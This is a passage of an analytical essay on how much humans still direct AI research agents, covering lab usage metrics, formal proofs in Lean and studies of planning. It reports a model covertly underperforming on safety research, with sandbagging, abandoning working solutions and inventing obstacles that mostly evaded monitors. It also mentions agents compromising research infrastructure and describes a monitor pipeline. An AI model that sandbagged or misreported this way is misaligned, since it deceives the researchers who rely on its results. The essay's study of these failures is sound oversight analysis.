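OpenAI also sorted what the agents wrote, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

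This fits the idea that people do the planning, but it is weak evidence because plans are short. If an agent writes a one-page plan and then 300 pages of code, planning makes up about a third of one percent of its output, even if the plan determined everything that followed. OpenAI says more directly that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is the company's description of itself, not a measurement, but Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) also reported in August that people still chose the research goals.

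OpenAI used this authority on 20 July, when it temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it restricted work on one model, Astra, to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but a 17.2% rise for other models offset about 85% of that drop. Those percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's leaders could stop a particular line of work quickly, but researchers then found other uses for most of the freed computing power.

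Agents may also be changing how researchers get advice. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI counts this as removing a bottleneck, which is probably right. But a specialist who helps fix an experiment can also ask why the researcher is running it, and researchers who go to an agent instead may never get asked.

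### How OpenAI classified successes and interventions

OpenAI used another agent to classify whether agents had succeeded. The classifier judged only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth outcome", meaning evidence of what happened. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably have taken a person, excluded those with an uncertain outcome, and dropped any point on its success chart based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

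Success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty from January to July. But in the last six months of data, humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. OpenAI concluded that agents still need "significant human steering", especially on complex tasks.

OpenAI doesn't define "intervention", so telling an agent which folder to use might count the same as telling it that the whole experiment is misconceived. The figure also doesn't show whether the interventions were needed. Some of the agents might have recovered alone, but OpenAI can't tell how many without giving the same task to an agent that nobody interrupts.

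"At least one" is a measure that grows with the length of the task. Suppose an agent needs help at a constant rate, and half of all six-hour tasks get through without any. The share of tasks lasting T hours that involve at least one intervention is then

1 − 0.5^(T/6).

The chance that an agent needs at least one intervention is then 29% for a three-hour task and 94% for one lasting three working days, even though it needs help equally often per hour in both. On a project of several months, practically every agent would need an intervention at some point, so what the interventions were about would matter much more than whether there were any.

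Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look more independent than they are in research generally. A classifier can easily determine whether a training run restarted, but it will struggle to determine whether an agent drew the right lesson from an ambiguous experiment, where a researcher's direction is likely to matter most.

In the same publication, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Frequent interventions are consistent with the claim because, under this definition, people choose the tasks and direct the work.

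### Unaided success doubles by October

OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's summary, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

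The rate of unaided success can rise because agents succeed more often or because people help less often. Suppose that in March, 60 of every 100 tasks had succeeded, 37 of them with help. If 60 also succeeded in October but only 14 with help, the unaided rate would have doubled from 23% to 46% even though no more tasks succeeded. People would still have saved a lot of work, but the doubling alone wouldn't show that more of the research was getting done.

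Agents' success also varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This may be because monitoring mostly means noticing when something departs from a known pattern, while inference code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large system that many other people are changing.

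Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed thought less of agents' judgement than of their diligence. According to The Rundown AI, they criticised how agents reasoned about research and complained about "AI slop", a term for careless output that looks finished. In research, a faulty analysis can do more damage than bad code, because bad code may crash, while a confident misreading of an experiment can send a team after the wrong idea for weeks.

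In interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate important insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is the clearest sign in either publication that agents contribute to the choice of approach. However, the interviews covered only a sample of ideas, and "helped generate" could mean anything from proposing an idea to plotting the graph that led someone to it. Still, one researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than agents at coming up with ideas.

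OpenAI also surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, and people are bad at answering such questions. METR (2026) reviewed a similar use of a staff survey at Anthropic and found that the results provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the framing, and partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. OpenAI's survey does suggest that its researchers think agents can replace a lot of labour, even though they complain about the agents' judgement.

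Agent work kept increasing. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day in October, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. A forum user, Grendel1209 (2026), pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that in OpenAI's charts the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off while use of agents rose sharply. The cause could be a shortage of computers, which experiments need however quickly agents write the code, or a shortage of ideas that researchers think are worth testing. If computers are the limit, choosing which experiments get them becomes one of the laboratory's most important planning decisions.

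### What researchers choose to hand over

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and the tasks they chose changed between March and October. The Rundown AI notes that better agents and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise from 23% to 46%.

Those choices could have a large effect. Suppose researchers handed over only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs and writing code that serves models. The success rates in the first two rows of the table are OpenAI's, and the other numbers are invented.

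| | Share of tasks that are monitoring | Success at monitoring | Success at serving code | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Same agents, more monitoring | 40% | 79% | 25% | 47% |
| Better agents, little monitoring | 10% | 85% | 35% | 40% |

In the second row, overall success rises by more than half, although the agents are no better at either kind of work. In the third row, the overall figure is lower than in the second, although the agents are better at both kinds. The example is plausible because monitoring was one of the categories that OpenAI had seen grow most by August. But OpenAI also found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks over the year, which would lower success rates and hide some of the agents' improvement. Grouping tasks by length only partly solves this, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly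 in difficulty.

Weighting October's success rate for each kind of task by that kind's share of tasks in March can remove part of the effect. The result shows what the agents' overall success rate would have been in October if researchers had kept delegating the same mix. This would still not account for the skill that researchers gain within each kind of work, such as learning which monitoring jobs an agent will fail at. A better test would give the March and October models the same random sample of tasks, including some that no researcher would have delegated.

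Changes in what researchers delegate are evidence about who steers, though they also make it harder to measure how good the agents are. A researcher who gives the agent a monitoring job and keeps a delicate piece of engineering for herself has made a planning decision. A rising success rate may be partly due to people getting better at deciding what to delegate.

### Anthropic and Google count different things

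In September, Anthropic published its own measure, which found that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). On Anthropic's scale, "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so the person still chooses the task. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

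凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal records, messages and documents from July, and arranged them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of automation. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time, which stops thousands of trivial tasks from dominating the result but gives no extra weight to a ten-minute decision that commits a team for months.

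The same report describes how Anthropic supervises its agents. In August, an automatic monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review. The 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a person. People's control over the rest therefore depends almost entirely on how well the software ranks them.

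In contrast, Google DeepMind's October figures show that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

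Comparing Google's 88% with OpenAI's 46% does not show that Google's agents need more steering. If a typical four-to-eight-hour task contained just two code changes, each with an independent 12% chance of needing nobody, only 1.4% of such tasks would run unaided, against the 35% that OpenAI reports. Google's staff might really step in that much more often, but the companies more probably define human involvement differently. Google may count a person who specifies a change at the start, which OpenAI would treat as ordinary delegation.

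Within weeks, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, described AI's contribution in stronger terms. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with October's finding of no significant speed-up, but both could be true. Progress may have changed since October, or each improvement may have become harder to find, so that steady progress now takes help the laboratory didn't need before. An executive's remark is also weaker evidence than a published index, and less specific about what the AI did.

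Neither statement establishes who directs the work. AI could be responsible for most of a laboratory's gains while people steered nearly every change, much as Sumner's agents wrote a million lines of code to a plan he had chosen. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on well-defined tasks, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI might be building its own successors with little human help within a year. For that to happen, agents would have to choose what to work on as well as speed up the work. Models did poorly when Epoch AI tested whether they could invent new research methods. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that six recent models were tried on its staff's real work and none met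 the standard it expects of an employee.

### Direction that is given but not followed

All these figures are based on the assumption that an agent that fails was trying to succeed. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, describes a case in which that seems to have been untrue. GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some AI safety research and didn't tell the people who had requested it. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and report obstacles that didn't exist.

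To measure the effect, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when it described the work as capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The lower completion rate coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work, and the gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

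Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade the systems that monitor them, would make many people uneasy too. OpenAI accepts that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. A refusal leaves the researcher in charge, because she learns that the work hasn't been done and can explain its purpose, do it herself or drop it. If the agent quietly does a worse job instead, she mistakes the poor work for a sound result.

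She would have little chance of noticing from the result alone. The model failed at most items under both descriptions, so a failure looks ordinary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10% with a standard statistical test, she would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.06² ≈ 490

graded items under each description, and more if the items in a task tend to succeed or fail together. A laboratory can run that comparison if it already suspects a problem. A researcher with one project has no second version of it under a different description. OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed the behaviour as well, which is a bad sign for any arrangement in which people see only what the monitors flag.

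If a researcher is comparing two ways of detecting deception in models and the agent does poor work on one, she will probably drop that method and think she has followed the evidence. Counting decisions would also fail to show the agent's influence, because the choice would be counted as hers even though it rests on the agent's report.

The registrar could face a milder version of this problem. Suppose she asks her agent to search the museum's old letters for signs that any object was stolen. If the agent makes little effort and reports that it found nothing, she will tell her director that the collection has no stolen objects. She would have been better off if the agent had declined, because she would know that nobody had looked.

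This matters for Christiano's argument, which relies on agents keeping their users informed because users want that. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour shows that ordinary training can produce a model that helps with most things but misleads people about some of them, and that a newer model can be worse in this respect than an older one. It doesn't refute Christiano, because GPT-6 Astra is not an act-based agent in his sense. The experiment covers one family of tasks and found a gap of six percentage points, so it doesn't show that agents routinely sabotage work they dislike. But a person who directs a long project has to allow for failures that better instructions may not fix, because the agent may have understood the original instructions.

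### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Most scientists work outside AI laboratories and use assistants more modestly. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

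When the scientists were exploring possible directions, they often asked the assistant to propose what to investigate. Once they were forming a specific research question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the assistant to refine or evaluate it. Assistants can therefore influence the start of a project, when a suggestion can shape years of work and will seldom appear in later records. This may be harmless if scientists treat the proposals like a colleague's casual remarks, but it is more worrying if thousands of scientists in a field receive similar suggestions.

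The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for greater scientific expertise. This is reassuring because it suggests they look more carefully where mistakes are harder to spot. The other two-thirds are difficult to interpret, since a scientist may have checked the answer in a library or at the bench, or may simply have believed it.

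*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and a backlog can grow for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a funding cut.

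A laboratory can do science faster while its backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose it used to think of 5 hypotheses a month and test 4, and with an assistant it thinks of 12 and tests 6. It now tests 50% more, but its backlog grows by 6 a month instead of 1, and the share it tests falls from 80% to 50%. The order of testing didn't matter much when the laboratory could test nearly everything, but now that half its ideas will wait, perhaps for good, whoever ranks them has a large say in what it discovers.

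Scientists may let the assistant rank the proposed experiments, since it wrote much of the list and can compare hundreds of proposals in a minute. They would still approve every experiment, but they would never consider the ideas near the bottom. A laboratory could test the ranking by running a few experiments each year chosen at random from the lower half of the list and comparing their results with those of the experiments the assistant ranked highly.

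## Mathematics: what people contribute when a machine checks the answer

A laboratory that ranks its ideas badly may not find out for years, but a computer can check a finished mathematical proof in hours. Agents can now write very hard proofs in the form the computer needs, so the people who run these projects no longer have to judge whether every step is correct. This makes it easier to see what else they contribute.

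### What a proof checker does

Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics that also checks proofs. A person or an agent writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof as code. Lean's core, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or from a few basic axioms.

Translating a proof into Lean by hand is slow because Lean requires every step, including those that a proof written for people skips because readers should find them obvious. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions one earlier translation that took about eighteen months of community effort.

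Checking by people is also slow and less certain. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Several mathematicians had been examining it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, according to Anthropic's announcement of its own Lean proof. Wiles took a year to repair it, with help from a former student.

Lean applies the same test to the millionth step as to the first, whereas people approving commands became less careful as a session went on. But Lean can have faults too, and it has had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof. Anthropic also ran its Fermat proof through a second, independently written version of Lean's kernel, so a false proof would have had to get past both.

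Someone who accepts a Lean-checked proof without reading it adds nothing but does little harm, because Lean would almost certainly have rejected an unsound proof.

### Who steered three large projects

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that the equations can break down, because a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A month earlier, Anthropic's agents had completed the first full Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In October the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

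| | Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | Fermat (Anthropic) | Classification (Axiom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal | Staff, from a famous list of open problems | A researcher | Staff |
| Who found the approach | Agents, with hints from staff | Mathematicians, by the 1990s | Mathematicians, over several decades |
| Who divided the work | Staff assigned groups, and agents coordinated within them | Agents, on a platform that people designed | Staff gave agents a blueprint and directed them |
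| Number of agents | About 10,000 | Dozens | Dozens |
| Time | 88 hours, plus 17 for the Lean version | 11 days | 24 days |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the fullest account of how people steered the work. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million each. They had a powerful new model in training, so they set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems and a few others. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

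About 100 agents then solved an easier problem, involving fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, so they moved agents over from the other prize problems and gave them the solution to the easier problem to build on. Later, staff used Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received insights this way.

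People made these planning decisions, but they couldn't have followed the work in detail. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages, which would take about 312 days to read at one every ten seconds, day and night. Staff relied on Codex to pick out what was worth passing on, so an agent also helped steer the work. OpenAI reports no comparison with an equally large group of agents that nobody guided, so it is unclear how much the steering helped.

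Staff didn't have to guess which problem could be solved, or even whether the equations break down. They could try every possibility because they would recognise a correct proof when they had one. This approach takes money as well as a checker. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The controversy in that headline is about where the ideas came from, which Lean can't show. OpenAI later learned that the rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a related problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Even on OpenAI's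 account, its staff tried these problems because of the rumour.

### Interventions that a log would miss

Anthropic's staff stepped in less, at least during the run. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic says they occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but doesn't count these comments. One comment was "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", which affects the order of the work but not its content.

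The most important intervention came before the run, when staff moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher behind the project, had designed with colleagues. In earlier attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me keeps a map of statements and their dependencies, so an agent can prove a statement by assuming the ones it depends on while other agents prove those separately. The move made the run work, but a log of the 11 days would leave it out and contain only a few remarks from people.

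The overall route came from published mathematics, but agents did most of the planning within it. They wrote the intermediate statements, estimated how hard each would be to prove, and usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. Their estimates could be far off. One step they expected to take weeks took 2 hours and 16 minutes. On the last day, a false statement passed one agent's review before another agent found a counterexample. Such mistakes wasted time but couldn't make the final theorem wrong, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of the false statement.

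Axiom seems to have used more people. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, eight of whom worked on the mathematics. Some of the others may have built software without steering any agents. The project also needed some new planning, because the 15,000-page published proof had faults that reviewers had evidently missed. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, besides many small errors. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the project had to use a different argument.

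In a smaller project, people contributed less to the approach than in any of these. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), solves a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The paper gives a method that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers' account that AI generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they then verified the argument before simplifying and clarifying it.

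In this case people checked the proof themselves and also made it understandable. Making it understandable may account for most of the result's value, because the new method will save few people time. The best earlier method that didn't use random choices took time proportional to n·α(n), where n is the size of the network and α(n) is at most 4 for any network that anyone could store. A method that uses random choices was already as fast as the new one. But mathematicians now have an answer, and they can learn from it if they can follow the proof.

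### Making sure the theorem is the right one

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but the statement may not be what people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

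In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean would accept it as a statement but reject any proof of it.

People would soon notice that mistake, because the agents would never finish. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a slip required n to be both above 2 and below 2, no number would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof within seconds.

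How much people have to read to rule this out depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only whole numbers and basic arithmetic, so they need to read only one line. Anthropic also used a separate tool to confirm that the line matched a reference version built only on Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. A faulty definition in the 13 million lines of proof couldn't have weakened the result, because the final statement uses none of those definitions.

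The classification is much harder to state. Buzzard finds that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's theorem means. With the checker, someone still has to read those lines, but not all 43.1 million. At 400 lines an hour, the definitions would take 14 hours and the full text more than 50 working years. The definitions would probably take far longer than that, since they are dense. They include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit into none of the regular families. When Buzzard wrote in November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

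Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that the agents managed to prove it. If they had defined the largest sporadic group, the Monster, incorrectly, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and the agents could not have proved it. The proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad, because a broader definition would make the list longer and the claim easier to prove. This is the error that a human reader should look for.

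People can also misread what a company has checked. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Among 290 results with code, Buzzard counted about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Someone who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume the check covered the whole paper.

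Even a correct statement may answer a narrower question than people expect. OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it, which the official prize problem allows. It does not cover a fluid with no outside force, which would need a separate theorem.

### Proofs that people do not understand

Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that the day after OpenAI released its papers, almost nobody seemed to have understood any of the proofs. One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for as long as he had known her, and the proof came with Lean code. Moshkovitz said reading the paper felt like reading "something written by someone who's on psychedelics", and complained that it named earlier work without explaining its relevance.

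Anthropic's Fermat proof is hard to read for other reasons. In an assessment Anthropic published, Claude said the proof isn't readable as mathematics. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. The proof is also hard to maintain. Moving it to a newer version of Lean meant changing 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair.

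Buzzard leads a project that is translating the same theorem by hand, with funding until 2029, and aims to leave a library that people can read and reuse. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says the agents' proof reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formal checking can now do. That seems right for Fermat, because mathematicians already understood the argument. For a new theorem, an unreadable proof shows that the theorem is true but may leave people no better at solving the next problem.

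STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because its organisers are worried about authors who can't explain their own results. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Authors who do this would probably be unable to answer questions or suggest where the research should go next.

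STOC now limits each author to five submissions and publishes every submission under its authors' names. All listed authors must be human. Each paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains it. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a person must give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. Reviewers can use AI too, so the committee isn't trying to keep AI out of the research.

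The rules are good evidence of what the committee fears, but they don't show how common such papers are, because the committee wrote them before it had seen any submissions. STOC then received 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years, despite the limit. Some of the increase may come from experts who now finish more work. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers done almost entirely by AI, and good enough for the major conferences, are becoming more common.

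A video tests whether authors understand a result, which is different from whether they directed the work. Khanna, Putterman and Song could presumably explain their algorithm well, although AI supplied its main ideas. Understanding matters more for choosing the next problem. People who know why a proof works can see which nearby problems it might solve and which it can't. If they know only that Lean accepted it, they have to ask the AI what to work on and have little basis for judging the answer.

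### When there is no checker

Most long projects have no equivalent of Lean, and the difference affects more than the final review. Lean also lets agents rely on each other's work. The Fermat proof used 29,511 theorems, and an error in any one of them could have broken it. Suppose nothing had checked them, and each had a 99.99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all of them were right would have been

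0.9999^29,511 ≈ 5%.

With Lean, each agent could build on thousands of results from others without judging them. The registrar's catalogue can still be useful with some wrong dates, so not every entry has to be correct. But if an agent misunderstands early what counts as one object, later agents will build the search page, the statistics and the loan records on that misunderstanding, and no program will reject their work.

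A checker also lets people make many attempts instead of relying on judgement. OpenAI's staff could run agents on every open prize problem and keep whatever worked. The registrar can't publish ten catalogues and wait five years to see which one visitors prefer. She could show rough versions to a few visitors, which would help with the search page, but she would learn little about whether the catalogue will still be useful in 2045. She has to choose with much less information, so her judgement, or the agent's, matters more.

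The mathematical projects also had unusually clear goals. Fermat wrote down his theorem around 1637, and the prize problems date from 2000. People at the AI companies chose from goals that mathematicians had already defined and agreed were important. These projects are strong evidence that agents can find an approach, and even organise the work, once someone has stated the goal exactly, but they provide little evidence about whether agents can decide what is worth doing.

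Checked proofs bear on Christiano's example of the particle accelerator, in which people had to approve a design they couldn't follow or go without it. A checked proof gives people good grounds to accept an argument that nobody understands. For the accelerator, though, Lean could confirm only that the design works according to certain equations. People would still have to decide whether those equations describe the real machine. The Navier–Stokes proof has the same limit. As OpenAI points out, a real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the theorem shows a case where the equations fail to describe fluids.

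People can make parts of an ordinary project checkable, which leaves them less to judge. The registrar could write a rule that every object in the old spreadsheets must appear in the catalogue exactly once, and let agents use any method to meet it. A short program could fully check the result against the rule, without anyone reading the agents' code. But two old records might describe the same vase and name different donors. Before writing the rule, she has to decide whether they count as one object, and she may need to look at the vase.

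## Whether plans improve as assistants become more capable

The registrar could ask her agent whether the two records describe the same vase, and then what the catalogue should be for. How far she should trust the answers depends on whether agents' plans are getting better, which can mean at least three things: following the plan makes success more likely, experts who read the plan prefer it to the alternatives, or the project built on it works out. A plan can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, sensible steps can help an agent avoid mistakes while it builds a catalogue that nobody visits, and a panel of curators might admire a proposal that the museum's messy records make impossible to carry out.

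### Agents that follow a plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether plans help a coding agent fix reported faults in real software. They analysed 21,120 attempts (16,991 in an earlier version of the paper), running the agent with four language models and varying the plan in its instructions. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code, and check the change. Other versions dropped a step, added one or changed the order, and in one setting the agent got no plan.

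All four models fixed more faults with the standard plan than without a plan. But a plan with a step missing was often worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small tried to reproduce the fault less consistently when the plan left out that step than when they had no plan, as if they had been told to skip it. So a registrar who writes a detailed plan but forgets to mention backups might get a worse result than one who only describes the job.

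Some of the harm came from badly formatted commands, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote in 349 attempts when the plan lacked the reproduction step and in 413 when the only change was an extra summary at the end. A summary can't have made the plan much worse, so this model's results mostly show how easily a change of instructions could disrupt its work.

The agents often departed from their plans. Liu and colleagues measured this with a score,

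compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of the plan's steps that the agent carries out, and order is the share it carries out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work the plan doesn't include. An agent that skips two of the four steps but otherwise keeps to the plan scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

A low score isn't always bad. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction step on easy faults and follow the plan more closely on hard ones, as a sensible engineer might. Each model also fixed some faults only when it had no plan. When it failed on these faults with a plan, the plan had usually led it to write a faulty test, and it kept changing the code to try to pass that test. But repeating the plan to the agent every five steps raised success, which suggests that some departures happened because the agent lost track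 of the plan.

The agents in these experiments didn't write the plan, which was a routine programmers have used for years. The results therefore show that a sound plan helps, but not that agents can write one. The study also can't show whether plans improve as models become more capable, because its four models are small or now old and don't form successive generations.

With newer models, a plan may matter less on modest tasks. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers plan two new features for a bookmark manager, using agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents then carried out all 32 plans unaided, and built the same features 16 more times without a plan. All 48 versions passed every test of the required behaviour. However, the tests missed a lot. One version passed even though the agent had stopped after the server side, leaving out the web and mobile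 changes in its plan.

### Ideas that look better than they turn out

Many studies of AI's ideas only ask experts which plan they prefer, because that is quicker than waiting for the results. Si and colleagues first ran a large study in which experts rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si and colleagues, 2025), they then recruited 43 expert researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas. Reviewers scored the finished projects, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ratings of the same ideas before they were carried out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the changes.

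| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness before the work was done (6.00 to 4.83) and lower on effectiveness afterward (4.13 to 4.78). The final gap is too small to establish that the human ideas were better, but the AI ideas had clearly lost their lead. Random assignment makes it unlikely that weaker researchers got the AI ideas, and Si and colleagues also ruled out changes made during the work as the explanation for the drop.

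The way the AI system chose its ideas may have contributed. It generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ran a tournament to rank the rest. Picking the most attractive of thousands favours ideas that the judge overrates. If the true quality of ideas has variance T and the errors in judging them have variance E, then on average only

T / (T + E)

of an idea's apparent lead over the others is real. When the two variances are equal, half of the lead is error. Reviewers would make the same mistake if they liked the same superficial features as the ranking program. A registrar who asks for a hundred proposals and takes the one that reads best should expect some disappointment for this reason, even if people wrote them all.

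These results come from models that are now outdated, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole experiment with models from 2026. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (July 2026) compares the overall range of AI ideas with that of ideas in papers by people. It doesn't carry the ideas out, so it can't show whether ideas from newer models hold up better.

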